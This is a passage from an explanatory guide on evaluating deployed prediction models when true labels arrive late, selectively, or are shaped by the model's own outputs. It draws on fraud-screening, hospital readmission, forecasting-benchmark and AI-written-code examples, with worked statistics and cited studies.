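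In simulations on 10,000 tests of each kind, the AUC computed from the remaining tests was up to 20% too low. A hospital that relied on it might withdraw a useful tool. Corbin and colleagues corrected the error by withholding a random 5% of the alerts, so that doctors ordered those tests as usual, and counting each result 20 times. This recovered the true AUC at every alert threshold they tried. They rejected the idea of estimating how often doctors ignore an alert, because doctors probably do so for reasons missing from the medical record.

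The simulation assumed that doctors follow every alert. The repair also means that some patients have blood drawn unnecessarily. At the bank, letting through a random 10% of flagged payments would cost about €800 a day in fraud. Phoning the cardholders gives the same labels without releasing the money.

The second example concerns heart attacks, where no one could control which cases were selected. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, whether a patient needed a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. Doctors know this only for patients whose arteries they have examined with a catheter. Among these patients, the models had an AUC of 0.740 to 0.770. Far more patients had neither a catheter examination nor a stress test. Among them,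 the models' AUC for predicting serious heart problems or death within 30 days was 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than chance and means that patients with higher risk scores tended to be safer.

This is probably because doctors use information the models lack. A patient with a normal ECG gets a catheter examination only if there is another reason for concern, such as severe symptoms or a worrying blood test result. Among examined patients, a normal-looking ECG can therefore be a sign of disease, even though it is reassuring in the general population.

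The two groups were scored on different outcomes, which could explain part of the drop but not all of it, because a model trained on heart attacks caused by a fully blocked artery, which are often visible on an ECG, scored 0.709 on the same untested patients and outcome. A model trained on unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, scored 0.310.

Schubert and colleagues then tested in a simulation whether weights could prevent the reversal. They used the weights to train the model, but the result applies equally to scoring it. Weights based on the model's own inputs made no difference, with an AUC of 0.378 either way. Weights based on the true testing probabilities, which took into account the clinical sign missing from the model's inputs, raised the AUC to 0.638. A hospital that doesn't record why its doctors order tests can't compute those weights.

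### How many reviews the bank needs

The bank's 15 reviews a day add up to 450 in 30 days. With a precision p of 53%, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/450) = √(0.53 × 0.47/450),

or about 2.4 percentage points. A fall in precision from 53% to 45% would stand out clearly after a month, but a fall to 50% would not. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 2,500 reviews, more than half of the month's flags, and more still if frauds come in bursts.

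The bank can estimate recall more precisely, with a standard error of about one percentage point over the same month, because it has complete labels for the frauds it missed and only has to estimate the number it caught.

The opposite arrangement, in which staff review every flag and the bank looks for missed frauds by phone instead of waiting for disputes, takes much more work. If staff call a random 100 of the 9,850 customers cleared each day, they find about six missed frauds in a month of 3,000 calls. Each of those frauds counts almost 100 times in the recall estimate, which has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points.

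The sample must also remain random after the computer has drawn it. If three of the day's 15 cardholders don't answer, trying them a few more times is more useful than calling three others. A thief who has taken over an account may have changed the phone number, so the customers who can't be reached could well be the victims. Suppose the 12 customers who answer confirm five frauds. Ignoring the other three gives a precision of 42% (5/12), but the precision for the full sample could be between 33% (5/15) and 53% (8/15).

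### Aiming reviews at uncertain cases

Some reviews tell the bank more than others. Suppose 850 of the day's cleared payments have middling risk scores and contain 16 of the 20 missed frauds, and the other 9,000 contain only four. Instead of making 100 calls at random, the bank can make 40 in the riskier group and 60 in the other:

| Group | Payments | Calls | Weight of each call |
|---|---|---|---|
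| Riskier | 850 | 40 | 21.25 |
| Safer | 9,000 | 60 | 150 |

The staff now find frauds almost four times as often, but the weights keep this from inflating the estimate. The standard error of the day's estimated missed frauds falls from 44 to 30, about the same drop the bank would get by doubling the number of random calls. In general, the ideal review probability is proportional to the square root of the chance of finding a mistake.

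Uncertain cases become the natural target when the bank combines reviews with stand-ins. It adds up the stand-ins for all payments, and then for each reviewed payment it adds

(true label − stand-in)/πᵢ.

If the stand-ins for the 150 flags add up to 90 frauds, and those for the 15 reviewed flags add up to 9 where staff find 8, the stand-ins overcount by 1 in a tenth of the flags. Scaled up to all 150, the correction is −10 and the estimate is 80. The stand-ins may be badly wrong without biasing the result, because the reviewed cases correct them on average. Noise comes only from differences between the stand-ins and the true labels, so a flag with a 50% chance of fraud is worth reviewing about 3.6 times as often as one with a 98% chance. This is a form of prediction-powered inference, which combines many machine predictions with a few true labels. *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference*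 describes choosing the most informative cases for labelling as a clear benefit when labels are expensive.

Active-learning systems choose the cases whose labels would improve a model most, and many pick only the cases the model is least certain about. That may be good for training, but it gives all other cases a review probability of zero. If the bank made all 100 calls in the riskier group, it would miss the four frauds in the safer group and any new scam that the screener rated as safe. The bank should give every payment a minimum review probability above zero and store each payment's πᵢ when it chooses which to review, since a later version of the screener would give a different value.

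### When the requested labels are late

Reviews also take time, and some finish sooner than others. Suppose the staff requested 15 reviews on Monday. By Friday they have confirmed all seven false alarms, because those customers recognised their purchases at once, but only four of the eight frauds. The finished reviews give a precision of 4/11, or 36%, while the full sample would give 8/15, or 53%. As with disputes, the bank avoids this error by scoring Monday's sample only after every review in it is finished.

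Sampling and delay together can leave long gaps in the record of a rare class. If the bank reviews a random share b of all payments, p becomes bp in Prati and de Faria's rule for window size. If a type of fraud affects one payment in 10,000 and the bank reviews 10% of payments, the window must cover 46 days, plus the delay, to have a 99% chance of containing a verified example. In a simulation with a window of 60 cases, a delay of 25 and half of the labels requested, 41% of windows contained no verified case of the rare class, although only 4% contained no case of it at all.

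Delay also makes it harder to choose the next case to review. Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022), in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, note that a system that ignores its pending requests keeps requesting reviews of the same kind of case. If the screener is unsure about a new parcel shop, it may request reviews of 50 payments there before the first result arrives, when five would have been enough. They guess the pending labels from the most similar recent cases with known labels, then choose the next request as if the guesses were true. This gave better accuracy than an earlier method that had to know the delay in advance. The duplicate requests waste money but don't bias the error record, provided the bank has stored the probabilities.

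Castellani and colleagues also found that alarms based on the requested labels worked badly when labels were few and late. On one artificial stream, ADWIN performed well only if the system requested more than a quarter of all labels and they arrived within about 200 cases. The researchers therefore used an alarm based on the inputs to time the label requests. After each alarm, the system requested labels at four times the usual rate for a while, then at half the usual rate until the total was back to its planned level. This raised accuracy considerably without increasing the total number of labels, though alarms based on the inputs miss some concept drift.

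The bank could do the same with its audit by reviewing 40% of flags for a few days after an alarm. Each reviewed flag from those days would count 2.5 times instead of ten. If the bank kept the old weight of ten, those days would count four times as much as they should in the month's precision.

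## What if the model's output changes the outcome or the label?

Blocking a card payment doesn't change whether it was fraudulent, so the bank can still get the label by calling the cardholder. A hospital that acts on a prediction may prevent the event the model predicted, and it may then have no way to learn what would have happened if it hadn't acted. The error record is then misleading even though every label arrives on time, because it counts the prediction of a prevented event as an error.

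Suppose a hospital's model predicts which discharged patients will be readmitted within 30 days. It gives 1,000 patients a 40% risk each, which is correct if the hospital doesn't intervene. The hospital then offers them all an early follow-up appointment, which halves the risk, so 200 patients return instead of the predicted 400. That gap is about 13 times the standard error and would exceed any reasonable alarm threshold, even though the model's original estimates were correct.

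Follow-up can also hide a real mistake. On another ward, the model predicts a 20% risk for each of 1,000 patients, and the hospital follows up all of them too. In the second year, the patients are sicker when they leave, but the model still predicts 20%.

| | True risk without follow-up | Predicted readmissions | Recorded readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ward | 40% | 400 | 200 |
| Second ward, year 1 | 20% | 200 | 100 |
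| Second ward, year 2 | 40% | 200 | 200 |

The second ward's record looks perfect in the one year when the model is wrong.

A model's output can change the outcome it predicts, an effect researchers call performativity. This can make a prediction come true. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) mention lenders who charge risky borrowers a higher interest rate, which makes those borrowers more likely to default.

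### Two kinds of error

Let Y be the outcome that occurs and Y(0) the outcome that would have occurred if nobody had acted on the prediction. The operator may want either of two averages:

- Observed error is the average of L(Y, f(X)). It answers a planning question, such as how many beds the hospital will need. On the first ward the right number was 200, so a forecast of 400 was a bad one.
- No-action error is the average of L(Y(0), f(X)). It shows whether the model correctly identifies the patients who need help. On the first ward it did.

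A hospital that uses the scores to allocate appointments needs the no-action error, but an ordinary record gives it the observed error.

"Nobody acted" also needs a definition, since doctors arranged some follow-up before they had a model. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) interprets a risk score as the risk under typical care without the model, which includes whatever the doctors would have done anyway. In the example they would have done nothing, so the risk under typical care is the same as the risk if nobody acted.

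To find out whether the model benefits patients, the hospital has to compare the health of those treated with and without the model's help, because neither error measures this.

### When a better score means worse care

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. It uses a model of six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it helped.

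Suppose the two groups are equally large. When everyone received radiotherapy, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survived six months. Without radiotherapy, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 20%. The model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the additional deaths widen the survival gap between the groups. An operator who tracked only the AUC would conclude that the launch had succeeded.

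The AUC can instead fall when a hospital starts treating high-risk patients who previously went untreated, because effective treatment makes their outcomes more like everyone else's. To interpret a change in AUC, the operator therefore has to know who received treatment before the launch and who receives it now.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a surprising result about calibration. If a model is well calibrated both before and after launch, then either it changed no treatment decisions or it changed them only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. The proof assumes that everyone or no one received the treatment before, and that nothing else changed. The second ward shows why the latter assumption matters. Its follow-up was useful, but rising risk cancelled out the effect in the record.

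### Do the predictions affect outcomes at all?

An operator may not know whether a model is performative, and ordinary drift detectors can't be used to find out. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) points out that they do not distinguish drift caused by the model from other drift.

Gower-Winter and Krempl propose an experiment that can run before launch. The operator assigns positive and negative predictions at random, lets people act on them and compares the outcomes. Without randomisation the two groups would differ anyway, since a good model separates people who were already different. If the outcome occurs at rates a and b in the two groups, the number of cases needed in each group, at the 5% significance level, is

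N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

The formula gives 41 patients per group for readmission rates of 40% and 20%, and about 4,600 for rates of 40% and 38%. These numbers are too low for planning. With that many patients, the test would miss the effect about half the time, because the formula sets the expected test statistic equal to the threshold. An 80% chance of detection takes roughly twice as many patients.

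They tried the test on data from a fashion website that had randomly varied where it displayed items. Position affected clicks in the men's data but not detectably in the women's. The effect was so small that even with samples of 100,000, the test detected it only 52% of the time.

A negative result doesn't prove that the predictions have no effect, because benefits to some people can cancel out harm to others. The test also doesn't account for label delay, so a hospital would have to wait 30 days after the last patient was discharged. It would also have to randomly deny follow-up to patients who might need it.

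### Monitoring only untreated patients

A less intrusive approach is to score the model only on patients whom doctors chose not to treat, since nobody altered their outcomes. But these patients are mostly low-risk, so, as with other selective labels, the model's AUC or error rate on them does not represent its performance on all patients.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, avoid part of this problem by monitoring calibration. They compare untreated patients with the same predicted risk over time, so it matters less how many patients at each level of risk go untreated. The comparison is valid if either of two conditions holds:

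- Conditional exchangeability: among patients with the same predicted risk, the doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. The comparison can also take other recorded factors into account.
- Time-constant selection bias: doctors may choose sicker patients for unrecorded reasons, but the resulting gap stays the same. Suppose the true risk is 40% among all patients with a given score and 30% among the untreated ones. If the risk rises by ten points for everyone, the untreated group shows a rise from 30% to 40%. Both levels are too low, but the change is right.

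In its simplest form, their monitoring procedure works like this:

1. Use an initial set of untreated patients to estimate how often the outcome occurs at each predicted risk.
2. For each later untreated patient, subtract the estimated risk from the outcome (1 or 0). The estimate may use only earlier patients.
3. Add up these differences from every possible starting point to the present, and keep the largest total, ignoring its sign.
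4. Simulate many records in which nothing changes, and set a limit that only a chosen share of them, such as 10%, ever exceeds.
5. Raise the alarm when the real total exceeds the limit.

If the model keeps learning, the hospital must use separate patients for retraining and monitoring.

In simulations, the false alarm rate was too high when the initial set was small, but approached the intended 10% as the set grew. After a large change, the median alarm came 80 patients later with retraining than with a frozen model. After a small change, fewer than half of the runs with retraining raised an alarm, often because the model had already recovered.

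The method's main weakness appeared when doctors trusted the model too much. In one simulation, they treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and risk changed most among patients already at high risk. Few of these patients went untreated, so detection took much longer. If doctors also changed how they chose whom to treat at the same time as the patients' risk changed, the probability of detection fell by 30%.

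Feng and colleagues also applied the procedure to old records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. A frozen model predicted nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia, and patients counted as treated if they had received at least two anti-nausea drugs. Monitoring began in December 2019 and the alarm went off in late 2020, though judging by the chart, the change had started in May. The pandemic had altered which patients had surgery, and the hospital had also changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The change in drug use could have altered which patients went untreated, so the alarm doesn't prove that the model's no-action error had risen. A version of the model that retrained after every ten patients raised no alarm.

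### Choosing what to monitor

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, ask which measure a hospital should monitor in the first place. Their example is also a readmission model, and they compare three criteria:

| Criterion | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of each class are right often enough on average | Easy to interpret | Can miss a problem in one group of patients |
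| The same, within each of several named groups | Finds problems in those groups | Needs a threshold for each group and more tests |
| Predicted risks are not too extreme in any group | Most sensitive | Harder to interpret, and can react to poor calibration that was there from the start |

A hospital can apply each criterion to ordinary records, where doctors decide who gets follow-up, or to data from patients it randomly assigned to follow-up. With ordinary records, the first two criteria require weights based on each patient's probability of treatment. The hospital has to estimate these probabilities in a separate study after launch, before monitoring begins. It also needs patients of every kind among both the treated and the untreated, which is less likely when the model is more accurate and doctors follow it more closely.

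In 12 variations of a simulation, risk rose suddenly after 500 patients. An unadjusted record raised an alarm fastest when the change affected everyone, but only because follow-up had already reduced its measured precision. In other variations it was among the slowest. Of the adjusted methods, the test for overly extreme predictions consistently detected changes best.

Randomisation gave more patients follow-up than the doctors' own choices did, which sped up detection of changes in outcomes with follow-up but slowed detection of changes in outcomes without it. It made little difference for the most sensitive criterion, so Feng and colleagues consider ordinary records a reasonable choice there. That conclusion depends on the records containing everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes.

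### Withholding the score at random

Randomly withholding scores avoids that assumption. Suppose the hospital hides the scores of 100 of the 1,000 patients on the first ward, and their doctors arrange no follow-up. About 40 of them return, instead of the 20 who would have returned with follow-up. The hospital can now estimate the no-action risk with a standard error of about five percentage points, but 20 more patients are readmitted. By comparing these patients with the other 900, the hospital also learns that follow-up works.

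A doctor who doesn't see the score can still arrange follow-up, so the hold-out group shows the risk under usual care. To measure the risk without follow-up, the hospital would have to forbid follow-up, which is harder to defend than withholding a score.

The ethical objection is that patients in the hold-out group get worse care for the benefit of others. Clinical trials usually justify randomisation by uncertainty about which treatment is better, but a hospital that already knows its model helps has no such uncertainty. Chislett and colleagues add that patients might reasonably expect their doctor to use an available score. Asking for consent would address that concern, but volunteers are rarely typical of all patients. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) argue in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that the problem grows as a model becomes part of standard care, because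 patients without a score may be at risk or receive less than their fair share of resources.

Chislett and colleagues reply that not having a hold-out group also harms patients. A model retrained on treated patients underestimates the risk of similar patients, who may then miss the treatment that protected the earlier ones. Patients in the hold-out group still have access to every treatment, and their doctors still use their own judgement. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) argues that many settings have no viable alternative to a hold-out group. Patients who received a score but no treatment are not a sufficient substitute, even if the hospital records every treatment.

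The reply is convincing only where a missing score does little immediate harm. Chislett and colleagues contrast two real models. One predicts the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year for patients in Scotland, and family doctors can look up the monthly scores. Withholding some of those scores would probably do little harm. The other, the Epic Sepsis Model, checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of a life-threatening reaction to infection. Withholding its alerts could lead to deaths, and Chislett and colleagues reject doing so even with consent.

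Randomising whole hospitals would at least treat all patients in the same hospital alike, but the quality of care would then depend on where people live.

### Adding prevented outcomes back

A hospital that records its treatments can instead estimate how many readmissions it prevented. Suppose it discharges 5,000 patients. The model flags the 1,000 with a 40% risk of readmission and does not flag the other 4,000, who have a 5% risk. Only flagged patients receive follow-up.

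| | Without follow-up | Recorded with follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients readmitted | 400 | 200 |
| Cleared patients readmitted | 200 | 200 |
| Precision | 40% | 20% |
| Recall | 67% | 50% |
| Specificity | 86% | 83% |

If the hospital knows that follow-up reduces the risk of readmission by 20 percentage points, it can calculate that 1,000 appointments prevented 200 readmissions. Adding these back to the flagged patients' total restores all three measures. If doctors already arranged some follow-up before launch, the hospital must subtract the readmissions that follow-up would have prevented anyway.

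Ansari and colleagues propose this method. In one of their simulations, the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points while the model stayed the same. The extra treatment made observed recall about 40% lower than its true value and observed precision about 65% lower. The corrected figures closely followed the true ones, although precision estimates were noisy at high thresholds, where few patients were flagged.

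The correction is accurate only if the estimated effect of treatment is accurate. If the hospital believed that follow-up reduced the risk by 10 percentage points instead of 20, it would estimate precision at 30% instead of 40%. Estimating the effect from ordinary records requires data on everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, and no test can confirm that the data are complete. The method also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts and makes one prediction per patient.

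Ansari and colleagues suggest that the effect often stays the same over time, so one estimate may be enough. But if follow-up halves the risk, the reduction in percentage points grows as the risk rises. Suppose the flagged patients' true risk rises from 40% to 60%. The hospital records 300 readmissions, adds back the usual 200 and estimates the risk at 50%, so it misses half of the rise.

Adding the treatment as a model input is risky. Sicker patients are more likely to receive treatment, so a model that isn't designed to estimate causal effects may learn that treatment raises the risk. Its predictions for treated patients would then be even further from their actual outcomes.

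### Asking experts what would have happened

Sometimes withholding treatment is unacceptable and its effect is impossible to estimate. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a comatose patient because they expect no recovery. If the patient then dies, we can't tell from the death whether a prediction of no recovery was right. Counting the death as a correct prediction would let a model score well by imitating the doctors' decisions.

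Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 such patients at one medical centre. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered, because doctors had withdrawn or limited life support for 867 and the other 562 had organ failure or another arrest first. In an earlier study, three to five experts had read each patient's case summary and estimated the chance of recovery with continued treatment. Most of their estimates were 1% or lower.

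Shen and colleagues scored each model separately on the two groups. For patients with known outcomes they used AUC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. For the others they measured the average distance from the experts' estimates. Here are three of their neural networks:

| Training | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Distance from experts |
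|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

AUC is nearly the same in every row, so tracking AUC alone would hide the difference. The network trained only on known outcomes predicted far better chances of recovery for patients with unknown outcomes than the experts did. This is unsurprising, since 68% of the patients with known outcomes had recovered.

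Learning to agree with the experts made the networks' predictions much worse. Predicting a 68% chance of recovery for every patient with a known outcome would give a Brier score of 0.218, which is better than either of these networks achieved. The strongly weighted network predicted low chances of recovery even for many patients who recovered.

Agreement with experts also doesn't prove that a model is right. The experts may share the pessimism of the doctors who withdrew treatment, and no later outcome can correct them. It is best to record their estimates separately, as Shen and colleagues do. Routinely collecting several expert opinions on every case is also too much work for most hospitals.

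### Reviewers who have seen the model's answer

A model can also distort a label without affecting the outcome. Suppose the bank's staff decide whether a payment was fraudulent using a file that includes the screener's verdict. They may look for evidence that supports that verdict, an effect known as anchoring. Suppose on an ordinary day they label 20 of the screener's 70 false alarms as fraud and overlook 10 of the 20 frauds it missed.

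| | True figures | Labels from anchored reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.90% | 0.60% |
| Precision | 53% | 67% |
| Recall | 80% | 91% |

Every measure improves because the reviewers' mistakes match the screener's. Labelling more payments doesn't help, since the new labels have the same bias. If the screener gets worse, anchored reviewers will accept some of its new mistakes too, so the record will understate the decline.

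Feng and colleagues (2023) describe a similar risk for readmissions. Emergency doctors may be more likely to readmit a patient whom the model had rated as high-risk. The readmission would be real, but the score would have helped cause the outcome that is then used as evidence of its accuracy. They list this "circular definition" as a possible source of bias but do not measure it.

The remedy is blinded review, in which reviewers don't see the score or the decision. If they review only flagged payments, they still know what the screener decided. The bank should also mix in cleared payments and remove other clues, such as a note that the payment was blocked.

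The bank can measure its own reviewers' anchoring by showing them the screener's verdict for a random half of the 450 flagged payments they review in a month and hiding it for the rest. If reviewers confirm 67% of the flags when they see the verdict and 53% when they don't, the difference is about three standard errors.

Hiding the score may deprive reviewers of information that would help them reach the right answer. The bank can ask for a blind verdict first, then reveal the score so that staff can use it when they decide what to do about the payment. Only the blind verdict should enter the error record. That verdict can still be wrong, for instance when both the reviewer and the screener miss a clever scam, but not because the reviewer copied the screener's mistake.

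### Retraining on outcomes the model has shaped

Distorted outcomes do more damage when they become training data. Suppose the hospital follows up patients with a predicted risk above 30%, and retrains its model on last year's results from the first ward. Of the 1,000 patients with a true risk of 40%, only 200 returned, so the new model learns a risk of 20%. It looks perfect when tested on last year's patients, with 200 readmissions predicted and 200 recorded. But once the new model is in use, similar patients no longer qualify for follow-up, and 400 in every 1,000 return. Retraining on that year's results would raise the predicted risk to 40% again and restart the cycle.

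I.M. Matters (2023) reported on a simulation that measured the damage using data from 130,000 critical-care admissions. A model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. A new mortality model trained after a kidney-injury model had been in use lost 8% to 15%. When both models were in use at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. These figures depend on how the researchers simulated doctors' responses. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes one of the researchers, Dr. Vaid, as recommending that hospitals track the patients affected by predictions.

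Retraining a model on its own predictions can amplify its biases. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes an image classifier that was retrained 90 times on a growing set of images, some with ordinary labels and some labeled by the classifier itself. It increasingly overused the label "dog", and the bias grew faster when more of the labels were its own. Yet overall accuracy improved by 2.4% when half of the added images had model-made labels and by 1.6% when 80% did, because the training set had grown from 50,000 images to 500,000. Someone tracking only the overall error rate would have seen the improvement and missed the bias, which separate records for each class could have revealed.

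Some researchers try to build models that need less retraining. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a model that uses only inputs that cause the outcome can remain stable after launch under certain conditions. Most operators will still have to retrain. They should record with each label whether anyone acted on the prediction and whether the reviewer saw it. They should also set aside some blindly reviewed or hold-out cases and use them only for testing.

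## Can language models and agents be tracked in this way?

Test-then-train evaluation can work for language models and agents, but the operator first has to decide what counts as a case, what counts as a mistake and which later event supplies the true label. Researchers developed the method for models that choose one answer from a short list, such as "fraud" or "legitimate". A language model instead writes free text, and an agent, which is a language model that can use tools such as a web browser, may take hundreds of steps to finish one task.

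No published study seems to have kept a full record of a deployed language model's answers to ordinary users and scored them as labels arrived. Live forecasting benchmarks come closest, but they take their questions from researchers and betting markets, not users. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) studies a deployed system, including its prompts and human reviewers, but focuses on finding and repairing failures rather than estimating how often they occur.

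### Choosing the unit, the loss and the label

Suppose the invented bank adds a chat assistant for cardholders. According to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), the log of such a system contains prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls, responses, ratings, edits, refusals and the users' later actions. None of these is automatically a true label. For example, a customer who stops writing may be satisfied or may have given up.

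The bank could keep at least three different records:

| Unit | What counts as a mistake | Event that supplies the label |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | It contains a false statement | Staff check it against the bank's rules |
| Conversation | The customer's problem remains | The customer contacts the bank again within 14 days, or doesn't |
| Task, such as replacing a card | The wrong card arrives, or none | The customer activates the card or complains |

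The error rate depends greatly on whether answers, steps, or whole conversations and tasks are scored. If 5% of answers contain a mistake and mistakes are independent, about 40% of ten-answer conversations contain at least one mistake. An agent, however, may take several wrong steps, correct them and still complete the task. Mistakes within a conversation also tend to cluster, as they do in card fraud, which reduces the effective sample size.

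Sometimes the best unit is a stretch of time. Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, consider software that acts on a model's latest answer until a new one arrives. For example, a call recorder should pause while a customer reads out a card number. If the model takes three seconds to decide this, the recorder captures part of the number even though the answer was correct. Lin and Wang therefore measure the share of time during which the decision in force is correct. For a model that never misjudges a situation but always takes L seconds to respond, this share is

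1 − KL/T,

where K is the number of periods with a different correct decision and T is the total time. The formula assumes that each period lasts longer than L. With ten periods in two minutes and a three-second delay, the model is right only 75% of the time.

In simulated tests, a model called Astra made the correct decision in 99.9% of cases when time was ignored, but its decision in force was correct only 49.5% of the time, averaged over faster and slower streams. A quicker model called Jev scored 62.4% on the first measure and 58.5% on the second. An operator who scored only the answers would have chosen Astra, even though it did worse in use.

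### Forecasts that time will settle

Forecasting questions fit the method well. Each has a probability, a date and usually a clear outcome, and the forecast rarely affects what happens.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prophet Arena, a live benchmark that adds 20 events a day from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if something happens. All models receive the same news and market prices, and the benchmark stores their forecasts at scheduled times before the outcome is known. It later computes the forecasts' Brier score, calibration and betting profit. Many models were well calibrated, but their forecasts incorporated new information more slowly than the markets did as the outcome approached.

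By October 2025, 1,367 events with 72,136 yes-or-no questions had resolved. The effective sample is much smaller than 72,136 because answers to questions about the same event can depend on each other. For example, if one team wins a championship, all the others lose.

Other benchmarks show how long labels take to arrive. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes half of its questions from prediction markets and generates the rest from databases of figures such as share prices. A new system gets its first results after about ten days, from database questions alone, and joins the main leaderboard after 50 days. The forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament from January to mid-April 2026 with 297 scored questions, which resolved between January and May. These waits are short because the organisers choose questions that resolve soon, so the results provide little evidence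 about the accuracy of forecasts for the next decade.

Even when outcomes are clear, an early score can be misleading. Suppose a model is asked whether each of 100 events will happen within a year. It gives each a 30% chance, and 30 of them happen, spread evenly over the year. After six months, 15 questions have resolved, all as "yes", because a question can resolve as "no" only at the end of the year. The Brier score for those 15 is 0.49, compared with 0.21 for the complete set. As with the bank's payments, the solution is to score each group of questions only after its deadline.

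An average Brier score also depends on the mix of questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who answers 50% and 5% respectively has an average score of 0.149. Predicting every rare event perfectly, while still giving 50% on the coin tosses, improves the score to 0.125. A forecaster who still gives 5% on every rare event could get the same score by correctly separating the coin-toss questions into those with a 72% chance and those with a 28% chance. Most people would find the perfect prediction of rare events far more impressive.

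### Have models caught up with human forecasters?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts came from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment sells forecasting services, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute also warns that its comparison becomes less reliable over time.

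Metaculus avoids this problem by having professionals and bots answer the same new questions and hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The table shows the score of a team of leading bots against a team of ten professionals, where 0 means they did equally well. The latest figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
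| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The gap between the professionals and the bots has nearly closed, but the summer result's p-value of 0.935 suggests a standard error of about three points, so the professionals could still be several points better, or the bots could be ahead.

ForecastBench's market questions pose a different problem because the prompt can include the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 sets of forecasts were significantly less accurate than the market price on the due date, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The due-date price is hard to beat because it is newer than the price in the prompt. But 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did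 no better than a forecaster who copied the older price. Much of a high score may therefore come from the market price.

Dominus also found that the superforecasters' published score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. ForecastBench computes the market score as

100 × (1 − √(D + C)).

D is the forecaster's average squared error minus the market's on the same questions, and C is the market's average squared error on all questions in the pool. The superforecasters' D stayed at −0.0173, but C rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as the pool became harder. An operator who tracked only the published score could have mistaken the rise in C for a decline in skill, just as the bank could mistake a rise in fraud for a worse screener.

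Researchers can avoid waiting for outcomes by asking models about past events as if they hadn't happened yet. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) does this with an archive of older web pages. The forecast date must come after every model's training data ends, because no archive can remove what a model has already learned. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on claims of superhuman forecasting based on such tests, since many of the studies report that later information leaked into their tests. Such leaks can't affect a forecast stored before the event.

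### Reverts as late labels for code

Programmers usually submit code as pull requests, proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the product. If a merged change causes trouble, the team can revert it. A revert is a late label, though a less reliable one than the outcome of a forecasting question.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly.

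This doesn't show that AI-written code was as reliable as human code. He and colleagues counted the pull requests that reverted earlier changes but didn't trace each one to the change it undid, so they couldn't compare how often teams reverted AI-written and human-written changes.

Growth in output can also lower the share of reverts. Suppose a team reverts 2% of its changes, always a month after merging them, and merges 1,000 changes in March and 2,000 in April. The 20 reverts in April are 1% of that month's changes, although the code is no better. Output at the real company took ten months to double, so this effect would be much smaller there if reverts came quickly.

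He and colleagues also checked whether more bug fixes followed AI-written changes. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same code repository than after merging other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so the extra fixes probably reflect busier developers more than worse code. The test is rough because it lacks data on which files each change touched.

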